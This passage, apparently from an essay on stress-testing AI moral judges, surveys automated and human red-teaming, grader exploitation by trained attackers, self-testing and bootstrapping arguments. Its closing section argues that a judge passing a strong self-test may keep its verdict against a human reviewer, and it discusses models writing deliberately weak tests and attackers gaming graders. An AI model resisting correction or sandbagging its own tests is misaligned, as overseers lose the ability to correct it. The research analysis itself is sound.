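Tava's records also show that one kind of attack can dominate even when its advantage is modest. Late in training, more than 80 percent of the attacks from the run with the learning defender began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded 62 percent of the time, while the others, which the attacker had mostly abandoned, still succeeded 52 percent of the time. The ratio between the two rates is close to the 1.2 in the example with two kinds of variant.

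In every update Tava examined from the earlier runs, the successful attacks were also more like one another than the attacks in the full set were. New attacks that most resembled an earlier success on the same request did better than the rest by 10 to 15 percentage points. This pattern fits the explanation that the reward reinforces whatever already works. Tava did not change the reward to test that explanation, and did not measure whether an update made particular attacks more likely.

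The timing suggests that a tester should save copies of the generator during training. After eight updates, the attacker with the learning defender succeeded within eight attempts on 92 percent of the requests, and its attacks were slightly more varied than before training. Sixteen more updates raised the success rate to 100 percent but nearly halved the variety of the attacks. The earlier copy could be more useful to a tester looking for different kinds of errors.

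### What a coverage figure depends on

A count of tactics depends on the categories used to sort them. Suppose a generator writes 100 variants of the tea dilemma: 25 change the weather, 25 the drink, 25 the time of day and 25 the length of the relationship. If each of these changes has its own category, the effective number of kinds is 4. If the categories are instead "trivial detail", "narrator" and "question", all 100 variants fall under "trivial detail" and the effective number is 1.

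A fixed list of tactics also hides new ones. GPT-4o had to choose one of 35 tactics for every attack, so it would have given an unfamiliar tactic the nearest familiar label. Tava used seven categories and an "Other" label for attacks unlike any of them, but none of the successful attacks pooled from the start and end of training received it. Either the attackers stayed within the seven categories or the threshold for "Other" was too high, and the count can't show which.

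Measures of textual distance don't depend on the list of categories, but they can disagree with measures that do. In one of Tava's runs, the attacks became more evenly spread across the categories during training, while attacks in the same category became more alike, with the average distance between them falling from 0.208 to 0.130. Neither measure estimates what share of all possible failures the attacker can find, because nobody has a complete list of those failures.

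The figures also depend on a grader that makes mistakes. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker may earn its reward by finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the defender. Wallace and colleagues report that some of OpenAI's attackers did something similar, commonly exploiting ambiguous cases, such as requests for which an automatic check would mark an ordinary reply as a violation. Tava used a single classifier and no human audit, so the advantage of the dominant opening could partly reflect that classifier's bias.

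Such mistakes do more harm in training than in an ordinary test. Suppose a moral generator starts with equal numbers of fair and unfair variants. The fair ones flip 25 percent of verdicts. The unfair ones add a damaging fact and flip 90 percent, and the validity filter wrongly accepts a third of them, so they earn a reward 30 percent of the time. The ratio of unfair to fair variants again grows by a factor of 1.2 per update. After 24 updates, 99 percent of the variants are unfair, though the filter still rejects two thirds of them. Most of the flips that pass the filter would then be false alarms.

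Even a mathematical guarantee has this limitation. Liu and colleagues prove that if self-play reaches an equilibrium, in which neither role can do better by changing its strategy, the defender will answer every attack safely, meaning that the grader will give each answer an acceptable score. Their trained defenders also did better according to other graders, which is good evidence that they had become safer, but those scores don't show whether the attacker covered the failures that all of those graders miss.

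### From harmful replies to changed verdicts

None of these researchers trained a generator to change moral verdicts, but the search should behave similarly, because a generator rewarded for each flip has the same incentive to repeat a method that works. A test normally leaves the judge unchanged, which resembles the frozen-defender condition, where the search narrowed soonest. The same remedies could also help. A tester could assign the kinds of change to make, train the generator against several judges, or reward it only for flipping the verdict on a dilemma where no earlier variant had done so.

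Training also provides little signal about errors that the judge repeats on every variant. If no variant of a dilemma changes the verdict, every reward is zero, and so is every advantage. The same usually happens when a revealing variant exists but is very rare, though the generator may still find it if a method learned on other dilemmas works there. Training can therefore raise the share of errors that a generator finds in practice, but it can't help with errors that no variant reveals.

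The success rates should not carry over to the search for mistaken verdicts. People can often agree that a reply is harmful, and in some of OpenAI's tasks a program can check whether the defender broke an explicit rule. But to recognise an unjustified change of verdict, the grader has to compare two answers, rule out noise, and decide whether the two versions of the case are morally equivalent, which requires the kind of judgment under test. A trained attacker's 96 percent success rate at eliciting unsafe replies is therefore almost no guide to how many mistaken verdicts a similar generator would expose.

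Self-play raises a further difficulty if the judge trains too. A judge rewarded for keeping its verdict under every variant could learn to ignore the wording, but it could also learn to find no one at fault in any dilemma. Its verdicts would then never flip, and all its mistakes would be stable errors. Liu and colleagues faced a similar problem, because a defender can avoid harmful replies by refusing every request. They mixed in harmless requests and penalised the defender for refusing them. Training for a moral judge could similarly include variants that change a relevant fact, such as one in which the man hides the tea, and penalise the judge if its verdict stays the same when it should change. Someone would have to decide when it should change, so this training would need at least a partial answer key.

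## Tests written by people

A trained generator gets better at making changes that already work, but it may never try other kinds. People can write the variants instead. A woman whose boyfriend has questioned her choice of drink for three years might retell the tea dilemma in a way that no model would. But several published comparisons favour automated testers, which makes it hard to show that people find failures models miss.

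### Contests between people and automated testers

Most of these comparisons come from security testing, where a tester tries to make an AI system break its rules. In the most recent one, OpenAI compared GPT-Red, its trained attacker, with human testers. Both tried to mislead GPT-5.1 with instructions hidden in material it would read, such as a web page. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios and the human testers in 13 percent.

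*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. In a typical task, the user had to make a chatbot reveal a secret string of text. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5 percent of the tasks they tried, compared with 47.6 percent for users who worked only by hand.

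The "automated" testers in this study were people running scripts. In 187 of the 347 cases counted as automated, the user had also tried by hand. Users chose whether to automate, so those who did may have been more skilled or more determined. The researchers' first sorting rule also counted sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Part of the gap may therefore exist only because people who keep trying succeed more often.

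Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 for automated ones. Easy tasks explain some of the difference, since few people would write a script for something they can solve in two minutes. But in one published example, the user changed the approach instead of trying minor variations, and got the secret string on the twelfth attempt by asking the chatbot for a riddle and its answer.

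In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models 70 Crucible tasks to solve without human help. The models usually took minutes on the tasks they solved, while people's average times ranged from half an hour to more than 2,400 hours. The longest averages can't be working time, because 2,400 hours is 100 full days. Mulla and colleagues counted all the time from a user's first attempt to the successful one, including breaks, and the *AIRTBench* averages probably include breaks too.

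The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 tasks. None of the twelve models solved a task called extractor2, although 99 of the 444 people who tried it did. The models made more than 100 attempts at it, and at least one would almost certainly have succeeded if each attempt had the same 22 percent chance as a person's. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably solve more of the tasks.

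*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared an automated tester with fixed collections of human-written prompts, not with live human testers. The tester's prompts drew harmful replies from one small Llama model 90 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for one of the human-written collections. But the tester had an advantage because it could revise its prompts after seeing the model's replies.

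Another result in the paper favours prompts written by people. The researchers tried a single prompt that an expert had written to get past models' safety training. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most resistant of their four targets, it succeeded in 14 percent of cases, while four automated methods succeeded in 0 to 5 percent. Only AutoRedTeamer did better, at 28 percent, and its starting library included the expert's prompt.

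### Failures outside the list

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts that automated testers win such contests but argues that the contests measure only how well a tester searches. Every benchmark has a *threat model*, the set of harms, attacks and contexts its developers chose to include. A tester can search that set thoroughly without learning that something is missing from it. Gaikwad uses the term *threat-model coverage gap* for the difference between the population a threat model covers and the population that uses the system.

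The argument relies on parallels with other fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged a system mainly by its mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation, deployment mistakes or human procedures. Researchers with other backgrounds later showed how to recover a secret key from the time a calculation takes or the current it draws. According to Gaikwad, decades of improvements in automated code-breaking had produced no such attacks.

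Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, are a medical parallel. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and the calibration was sound for the people included. But a 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device read as normal.

These cases show that a careful test can miss a whole population, but they are analogies and don't measure how many failures human testers would find that an automated search would miss. Noticing a gap may also not be enough to close it. Researchers had documented the oximeter problem by 2005, but manufacturers did not fix it.

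Gaikwad's claim that an automated tester can't detect a missing category is also less certain for language models than for older software. A model can propose new categories when asked, though it may keep proposing familiar ones. Gaikwad says it would count against the claim if an automated tester confined to an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as testers from those cultures do.

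In the paper's one small experiment, Gaikwad used software to translate 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe replies in English, but 35 of its 375 replies in the other languages (9.3 percent) were unsafe. A small classifier labelled the replies, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. The experiment supports the view that English tests miss failures, but it isn't evidence for using human writers, because a person had the idea of changing the language and software wrote every variant.

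Developers might close the gap by learning from failures after release. Gaikwad agrees this helps, but points out that the databases of such failures draw mostly on English-language news. Developers are therefore less likely to hear about harm to people missing from those reports.

Gaikwad proposes scoring search and scope separately. Search is how efficiently a tester finds failures of the kinds already on the list, and scope is how quickly it adds new kinds. Suppose a judge writes 1,000 variants of Reddit dilemmas, all of four familiar kinds, and gets 80 fair, repeatable flips. A group of people writes 100 variants and gets 15 flips, 10 from the familiar kinds and 5 from two new kinds (telling the story in another language and swapping the sexes of the couple). The judge finds more flips, but only the people add new kinds. The judge can then write another 1,000 variants of those two kinds.

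To score a test, someone has to decide what counts as a failure. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends automation for exercises with clear limits but notes that people often disagree about whether an output is harmful. At one public event, a team of judges worked all weekend to assess every report by hand. Testers would face the same difficulty with a new kind of moral variant, because they would have to agree that the change was irrelevant to blame.

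### People choose the changes and a model writes them

Before language models could write fluent variants, researchers wrote many of them by hand. In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, which gives testers a grid of abilities to check and types of test to use. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't change the answer, while a directional test makes one that should shift it in a known direction. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many faults as those without it. Evidently, people also overlook kinds of change when they work without a list.

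In the same year, Gardner and colleagues proposed *contrast sets*, for which the experts who built a dataset make small edits to its examples, usually changing the correct answer. A contrast set for the tea dilemma might include a version in which the man hides the tea. That edit may well change the right verdict, so it isn't a perturbation. An expert who writes down the expected verdict for each version can expose a mistake even if the judge gives every version the same verdict, though other people may dispute the expert's moral judgment.

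In a mixed method, people choose the kinds of changes and a model writes them. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) used this method in AUGMENT, the system they present in *Say It Another Way*. They took five kinds of rewording from research on language: changing prepositions, substituting synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, making the style more formal, and using African American English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the paraphrases, and software removed those that broke the instructions, changed the meaning or sounded unnatural. For comparison, the researchers also asked both models for paraphrases without specifying a kind of rewording.

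Nine other models then answered the original and reworded questions. Averaged over all five kinds of rewording, the results were similar to those from unguided paraphrases, but some kinds had opposite effects. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal stereotypes, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by only 0.12 percent overall. It rose by 1.92 percent when the style was more formal and fell by 1.6 percent when synonyms replaced some of the words.

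The differences were larger when the researchers also separated the questions by topic. Switching between active and passive voice lowered Gemma3-12B's accuracy by 7.34 percent on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1 percent on questions about sexual orientation. Unguided paraphrases lowered it by 3.49 percent and raised it by 0.22 percent, respectively. These are relative changes, so a fall of 7.34 percent would take a model from 80 percent accuracy to about 74 percent.

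Faulty paraphrases may account for much of that result. When the researchers compared their filter with human annotations on another part of BBQ, only 42.6 percent of the voice changes it accepted met the annotators' standards. The generators had often added synonyms or deleted relevant content. For changes to a formal style, the figure was 92.6 percent. On general-knowledge questions labelled "Global Facts", rewriting in a formal style lowered Gemma3-12B's accuracy by 4.44 percent, while unguided paraphrases raised it by 2.44 percent. The fall may involve only a few questions, since a drop from 45 correct answers to 43 would give the same percentage.

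The study measured accuracy on questions about stereotypes and general knowledge, so it doesn't show how often moral verdicts would flip. Its main lesson for a moral test is to sort the results by kind of change and kind of case before averaging them. For example, formal writing might make a judge harsher on narrators who describe a quarrel at work and more lenient on those who describe one at home. These effects could cancel out in the overall share of narrators the judge blames.

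A model may also lose what a person wanted to add when it writes out the variation they suggested. Gaikwad cites an experiment with 118 people in India and the United States, in which AI writing assistants shifted participants' text towards Western styles. If someone in Mumbai suggests retelling a family quarrel from the mother-in-law's side, the model may write her as an American would imagine her. The person who suggested the variation should therefore read the result.

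### What limits human testers

People working for a developer may have little freedom to choose what to test. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, using the first two interviews to refine their questions. Of the other 15 people, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which some described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One participant, however, collected false stories from the web and had ChatGPT rewrite each one in several versions, much as AUGMENT's generators reword a question.

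Some testers worked within limits as fixed as a benchmark's. One, at a social media company, monitored an assigned set of keywords, and his team's discussions stayed within that set. Another received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. A third said that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for faults from the same angle, which made them less creative. People who work closely with a judge's developers might therefore share some of its blind spots.

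Management could also discourage testers from finding too much. Testing often began only after the product was complete, when a serious fault would be expensive to fix. One participant's boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win.

The researchers recruited a small sample through online networks and personal referrals. Only two participants were women, and more than half had less than a year of experience. The interviews are good evidence of how these testers saw their work, but they can't show how many failures the testers missed.

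*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites research that found similar limits elsewhere. Most tests were in English, and most employees who ran them had little expertise in linguistics, history, law or ethics. Majumdar and colleagues recommend teams that include ethicists, policy experts and specialists in the system's intended use. Such teams should produce a wider range of variants, but expertise doesn't remove framing effects. The order of the trolley cases shifted philosophers' verdicts about as much as other academics'.

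People can also disagree about whether a variant is fair. Chataigner and colleagues measured agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For the two generators, kappa was 0.76 and 0.92 on paraphrases that changed prepositions, but only 0.23 and 0.16 on synonyms. Deciding whether a change affects who is to blame is likely to be harder than deciding whether a synonym is acceptable. None of the annotators had formal expertise in African American English, although they had to judge whether paraphrases in it sounded natural.

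Writing variants by hand is also slow. The study of Reddit dilemmas used nearly 30,000 variants, which would take one person about 2,500 hours to write at five minutes each. So people will usually add more by suggesting new kinds of change, checking disputed variants and supplying expected verdicts than by writing every variant themselves. They can also contribute examples of their own mistakes, which improved model-written tests in programming.

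None of the studies described here had both people and a judge write variants of the same moral dilemmas, so none measures how many contradictions each set of variants would expose. A fair comparison would give the people and the judge the same dilemmas and budget. Reviewers would then filter the mixed variants without knowing who wrote them, and the judge would answer each accepted variant several times.

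The overlap between the two sets of results would also give a rough estimate of how many contradictions both missed. Suppose the judge's variants expose contradictions in 90 dilemmas and the people's variants expose them in 60, with 45 dilemmas in both groups. Together they have found 105, including 15 that the judge's variants missed. If the two searches were independent, the judge's variants would expose 75 percent of all the contradictions, the same share as they did of the people's 60 (45/60). The total would then be 90/0.75, or 120, leaving 15 still to find.

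That estimate would probably be too low, because some contradictions are easier for everyone to find, so the overlap would be larger than if the searches were independent. People who had used the judge for ideas would overlap with it even more, so the comparison should include some writers who had not.

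## What passing one's own tests justifies

A judge can pass more consistency tests than it used to without getting better at moral judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small language model on moral arguments that the model graded itself. Afterwards, its verdicts depended much less on the order of the options. But it sided with narrators about as often as before, accepted users' framing more often, and did worse at identifying the moral of a fable.

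### A model that graded its own arguments

The model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-4. The researchers had a larger Gemma model extract dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*. A logic program then checked that a person in each situation could fulfil either of two duties but not both, so that no compromise could resolve the conflict. The program accepted 156 dilemmas.

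For each dilemma, the small model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared all 28 pairs of arguments twice, once in each order, and chose the better argument each time. If its preference depended on the order, the comparison counted as a tie. Training made the model more likely to write arguments like the winners. The reward did not depend on whether a verdict was right, or on whether it stayed the same when the options changed places.

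The table shows how the model did on other researchers' tests before and after training. The last column is for the untrained model with four chosen examples in its prompt.

| Result | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Conflicts in which it sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
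| Replies that accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Fables whose moral it identified | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

The second row comes from *ELEPHANT*'s paired test, in which each party to a conflict tells their side. The difference of 1.3 points is too small to count as an improvement. The fall on fables is more likely to be real, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 4.8 points. The third row is less certain, because the model graded its own replies. A larger Gemma model regraded them and found that 54.3 percent of the original replies accepted the user's framing, ten times the small model's figure. It also found a 4.3-point increase after training, so the increase is better supported than the rate itself.

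Some of the flips that disappeared may not have been errors. A judge that considers two options equally good can reasonably choose either, and the first row covers dilemmas selected for being ambiguous. Training made the model more decisive in general. Its share of indirect advice fell from 25.5 to 6.2 percent.

Although the training made the model's verdicts more consistent, it made the model less consistent at grading arguments. When the model compared arguments written by people, its preference depended on their order in 29.9 percent of pairs before training and 38.5 percent afterwards.

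De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran two more versions of the training to see whether design choices explained the results. They trained the main version only on its visible answers, not on the reasoning it wrote first. One alternative also trained the reasoning, and the other used invented dilemmas instead of ones from novels. Both kept nearly all the improvement in order flips, but sided with narrators 3.7 and 4.6 points more often than the main version. Training the reasoning recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points lost on fables but raised acceptance of the user's framing by a further 5.8 points.

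A low flip rate was also easy to get without training. Four examples picked at random cut order flips to 4.3 percent, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 81.4 percent of replies. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that a model under pressure to reach a verdict uses the most readily available premises, which are the user's.

The study used only one small model and ran each version once, so the confidence intervals don't cover differences between training runs. No version used a separate grader, so the results can't show whether self-grading mattered. The fable test accepts only one moral per fable, although people might defend others. Swapping the options is a fixed rule, not a variant the model thought of. A self-test that retold each conflict from the other side would have exposed the remaining bias toward narrators. The study is therefore better evidence against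 generalising from one kind of test than against self-testing as a whole.

### How much a pass should raise confidence

A passed test supports a verdict only to the extent that right verdicts pass more often than wrong ones. Suppose a tester is 80 percent confident in a verdict before the test. Right verdicts pass 95 percent of the time, and the other 5 percent fail because of noise or an unfair variant. Wrong verdicts fail at the catch rate, c. By Bayes' theorem, confidence after a pass is

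P(right | pass) = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × (1 − c))

| Catch rate | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 80.9% | 66.7% |
| 30% | 84.4% | 40.0% |
| 60% | 90.5% | 25.0% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 18.2% |

With a catch rate of 60 percent, a pass raises confidence from 80 to 90.5 percent. With a catch rate of 10 percent, a pass adds less than a point. If the test flags right and wrong verdicts equally often, the result should not change confidence at all. Failing a weak test can still be informative. At a catch rate of 10 percent, a failure lowers confidence by 13 points, about fifteen times as much as a pass raises it.

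The tester can't work out from the self-test results what share of wrong verdicts the test catches. Suppose 16 percent of a judge's verdicts fail, and the test wrongly fails 5 percent of correct verdicts. This could happen if 20 percent of the verdicts were wrong and the test caught 60 percent of those, or if 44 percent were wrong and it caught 30 percent. A verdict that passes would be right 90.5 percent of the time in the first case and 63.3 percent in the second.

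The starting figure of 80 percent also needs a justification. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, argues that reliabilism can help solve it. Reliabilism, in its simplest form, is the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. For a moral judge, this suggests basing the starting figure on how often its verdicts on similar cases have been right. But knowing which verdicts were right again requires an answer key.

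### The second copy of the newspaper

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who is unsure of a train's departure time and checks his memory by picturing the timetable. The mental picture can't confirm the memory unless he can test whether the picture is correct. Wittgenstein compares this check to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure its contents are true. *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* quotes the principle behind the comparison, that justification appeals to "something independent".

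The passage belongs to an argument about whether someone could have a language that nobody else could understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, every reading of that argument is controversial. The newspaper comparison is useful whichever reading is right. Every copy carries the same headline whether it is true or false, so a second copy should not change the reader's confidence in the headline. It could still reveal that the first copy was misprinted. Similarly, asking a judge the same question again can reveal a stray answer, but not an error that the judge makes every time.

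In Jonathan Vogel's example, which Titelbaum retells in *Tell Me You Love Me*, a driver named Roxanne uses this kind of repetition to build a track record for her car's fuel gauge. She has no idea whether the gauge works. Each day she reads it, believes what it shows, and concludes that it was right that day. After many days without a recorded mistake, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this reasoning *bootstrapping*. Vogel used the example against reliabilism. The gauge happens to be reliable, so each step seems acceptable under reliabilism, yet the procedure can't justify her conclusion. Titelbaum's diagnosis is that Roxanne's investigation could support the gauge's reliability but could never have counted against it.

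*Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen, 2010) describes someone who tests his colour vision by looking at coloured cards. When a card looks red, he concludes that it is red and that his vision worked. He could have known before starting that he would score every card as a success, so the successes can't confirm that his vision is reliable.

Cohen allows one exception. The person couldn't have known that he would see no signs of trouble, such as colours that seemed to keep changing. Their absence is some evidence that his vision works, but not enough to show that it is reliable, because the test would go just as smoothly if red things always looked green to him.

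A moral self-test is a more thorough search for signs of trouble. A new wording may change the judge's verdict, so the judge can't be sure that it will pass, and the test isn't bootstrapping in the way that Roxanne's is. But passing can directly support only the claim that the verdicts are stable. A judge that always gives too much weight to good intentions can be consistently wrong, like someone who always sees red as green.

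The test becomes bootstrapping if the judge uses its first verdict to decide which variants are fair. The judge will then reject every variant that conflicts with that verdict and pass the test no matter what errors it makes, so the catch rate will be zero.

Earlier trust in the judge doesn't turn this procedure into evidence that the judge is reliable. Cohen discusses an example by Jonathan Weisberg in which Starla knows that a newspaper is reliable. She reads its first sentence, believes it, and becomes slightly more confident that the next sentence is true. Cohen explains that even this small increase is unjustified, because she already expected the first sentence to be true and learned only what the sentence was. Likewise, someone who already trusts a judge learns nothing about its reliability by reading another of its verdicts and agreeing because the judge gave it.

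Philosophers disagree about exactly what to forbid. Vogel proposed that applying a rule cannot justify a belief in its reliability. Cohen objects that this forbids the earlier steps as well as the final conclusion, because the person with the cards uses his colour vision to establish each success. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough and that rejecting all such reasoning goes too far. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, finds recent attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge unconvincing.

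Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, is more lenient. To check whether a friend saw a goldfinch outside the window, you can look for yourself, ask someone else to look, or examine a photograph, all of which rely on somebody's senses. An argument that uses such checks to show that the senses are reliable doesn't include its conclusion among its premises, but anyone who accepts the premises is already relying on the conclusion in practice. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*.

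He argues that such reasoning can still justify its conclusion. Suppose that seeming to see a tree justifies believing there is a tree, unless there is strong reason for doubt. Then a person can build up a record of justified perceptual beliefs without first proving that perception is reliable, and use it as evidence that perception is reliable. If people needed a justified belief that a source was reliable before they could use it, that belief would have to come from a source that needed the same support, and so on without end.

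But the argument can't rationally persuade someone who really doubts the senses, because they won't accept its premises. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* adds that accepting Alston's view has more serious drawbacks than he thought.

This limit matters for a self-test because the people reading the results often doubt the judge's moral sense. They can still accept the count of flips, since anyone can see whether two verdicts differ, but accepting the judge's decision that a variant was unfair requires trusting the moral sense they doubt. A self-test is therefore more persuasive if someone else decides which variants are fair, even when the judge wrote all of them.

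### Why nobody escapes the circle completely

A defender of self-testing can reply that people also have to check their judgment by using it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that nobody can show that perception, memory or reasoning is reliable without relying on it at some point. Moral judgment looks similar, because a person who checks a moral verdict has to use moral judgment somewhere. If circularity made a model's self-test worthless, it would seem to make human ethics worthless too.

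The reply is right that no test of a moral judge can be free of moral assumptions. But Alston's argument concerns perception as a whole, not one person's eyesight. An optician can use her own eyes to test a patient's, and Roxanne can add ten litres of petrol and see whether the gauge moves by the right amount. One model's moral judgment is like one person's eyesight. Other people and models can examine the same dilemma. They must also rely on moral judgment, but theirs need not contain the same mistake.

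Another reply draws on *reflective equilibrium*, a method the philosopher John Rawls made famous. A person compares their judgments about particular cases with their general principles, looks for conflicts, and revises whichever seems less secure until everything fits. A judge does something very similar when it finds a flip, works out which verdict was wrong, and revises its view. On this account, ethics may have no better method, and a self-test is valuable because it reveals conflicts to resolve.

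This is a good argument for acting on flips, but a weaker one for trusting a pass. A judge that believes concern for someone's health justifies interfering could adjust its other judgments to fit that belief and reach an equilibrium in which no variant changes its verdict. Someone who started with a firm belief in people's right to choose their own drinks could reach a different equilibrium.

*Circularity and Stability* rejects two attempts to escape this problem, Alston's appeal to practical rationality and the philosopher Ernest Sosa's appeal to coherence, because neither lets us evaluate our sources of belief without relying on them. It concludes that we can only evaluate them from within. Even so, we can gain new considerations to evaluate them with. The girlfriend's objection to the verdict could show the judge a conflict that it would not have found by comparing its own beliefs, and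 under reflective equilibrium that conflict is a reason to reconsider.

### Whether mistaken values hide the variants that would expose them

A wrong value may survive every variant, and it might also influence which variants the generator writes. A judge that excuses the man because he was concerned about his girlfriend's health may treat the tea dilemma as a story about a health risk. Asked for counter-framings, it would make her anxiety milder, the tea weaker, or the man less knowledgeable about caffeine. It would not write a version about an adult who has to defend her choice of drink, because that doesn't fit its reading of the dispute.

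None of the experiments described so far tested this argument directly. It is plausible as an account of what a model would write unprompted, but weaker as an account of what it can write. GPT-4o told the stories of people it had called clearly wrong, and then often cleared them. The small Gemma model wrote arguments for five different ethical theories on request. A person or a fixed list can therefore get a model to write framings it would not have chosen.

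Assigning a model several moral theories to defend doesn't necessarily produce several independent critics. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tracked 101 features of their model's writing, such as sentence length and the use of "must". Training pushed 86 percent of them in the same direction whichever theory the model was defending. Most of these features are stylistic, so the arguments might still have differed in substance, but the rate of typically Kantian words in the Kantian arguments also fell, from 21.9 to 18.9 per thousand.

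A tester could measure how values affect the choice of variants by training one copy of a model to give more weight to health and another to give more weight to independence. The tester would give both copies the same hundred dilemmas and ask for ten counter-framings of each, without showing them any verdicts. Reviewers who don't know which copy wrote each list would then sort the framings by the value they challenge. If each copy mostly leaves out challenges to its own value, then values do narrow the choice of variants. If the lists are about the same, the narrowness probably has another cause, such as the general repetitiveness of model-written text.

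A blind spot is different from a weak test that a model writes on purpose, perhaps to avoid changes that it expects to follow a failure. A generator limited by its values may write better variants if given a list of kinds of change, but a model trying to pass could follow the list and still avoid any variant that it expects to be revealing. Greater ability would tend to help an honest generator find errors, but it would also tend to help a dishonest one avoid them. Passes and flips alone may not distinguish the two, so protection against a deliberately weak test has to include variants that the model did not write and cannot reject. The gaps described in earlier sections don't require such a motive, since models also failed to find their own decision boundaries on house prices.

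### Averaging verdicts across framings

A system could try to use the variants to correct its verdict instead of just testing it. It would judge the same case under several framings and take the average. Suppose the judge rates the man's blame from 0 to 10, and the right answer is 6. Its rating under framing k is

rating = 6 + b + eₖ

b is a bias that affects every framing equally, and eₖ is the additional effect of framing k, which averages out to zero. If b is −2 and eₖ has a standard deviation of 1.5, a single rating is typically off by 2.5 points, the square root of 2² + 1.5². Averaging nine independent framings reduces the scatter to 0.5 points and the typical error to about 2.1. With more framings, the error would approach 2. Without the shared bias, averaging nine framings would have reduced the typical error from 1.5 to 0.5.

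Averaging helps when the errors are mostly random, but it also makes a biased judge look more precise. The average over the nine framings would barely change if someone repeated the procedure, and a tester might mistake this consistency for accuracy.

Whether an error shows up as scatter depends on the mix of framings. Suppose the judge's only bias is to shift its rating by two points in favour of whoever tells the story. It rates the man's blame at 4 when he tells it and 8 when his girlfriend does. An equal mix gives the right answer, 6. If the judge writes eight variants from his side and two from hers, the average is 4.8. If it writes them all from his, the average is 4, however many it writes. The average of a self-written set therefore reflects any imbalance in the judge's choice of variants.

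The training of the small Gemma model illustrates both effects. The model compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and a preference that depended on order counted as a tie, so position could have little effect on the reward. But the model also tended to pick arguments with more words like "must" and "should", and swapping the order did not remove that tendency. The trained model used such words considerably more often.

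Averaging can also hide a contradiction that the variants revealed. Ratings of 5 and 5 have the same average as ratings of 0 and 10, but the second pair shows that the judge has no settled view. A system that averages its verdicts should also report how much they varied, and perhaps decline to give a verdict when they vary a lot.

### What this means for outside correction

An AI judge that has examined its own verdict from many angles might seem to need less correction from people. The best argument for this is that human reviewers are scarce and framing affects their verdicts too. A self-test can run on every verdict, so reviewers can concentrate on the ones that fail.

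Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts and 200 are wrong. Its self-test flags 60 percent of the wrong verdicts and 5 percent of the correct ones, which comes to 120 wrong verdicts and 40 correct ones. Reviewers who check those 160 could correct 120 errors, compared with about 32 if they checked 160 verdicts chosen at random. Good self-tests can therefore save reviewers a lot of work.

Passing a self-test with a high catch rate can justify the judge in keeping its verdict when a reviewer disagrees. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and the judge's has passed a test with a 60 percent catch rate, so it is 90.5 percent likely to be right. If the reviewer is right 75 percent of the time, and the two make errors independently, the judge's verdict is still 76 percent likely to be right after the disagreement. Real reviewers sometimes change a correct verdict to a wrong one, so the judge should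 not always defer to them as it would to an infallible reviewer.

The best argument on the other side is that a self-test is weakest on the errors that most need outside correction. In the example with 1,000 verdicts, 840 pass and 80 of those are wrong. Those 80 probably include most of the judge's stable errors, and they would be permanent if the judge refused correction on every verdict that passed.

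The 60 percent in that calculation is an average over all the judge's errors. A reviewer may be objecting to a kind of error that the self-test never catches, such as giving too much weight to good intentions, and in that case a pass is no reason to think the reviewer is mistaken. If the verdict was 80 percent likely to be right before the test, and the reviewer is right 75 percent of the time, the disagreement should lower that figure to about 57 percent. If the reviewer is right 90 percent of the time, it should fall to about 31 percent.

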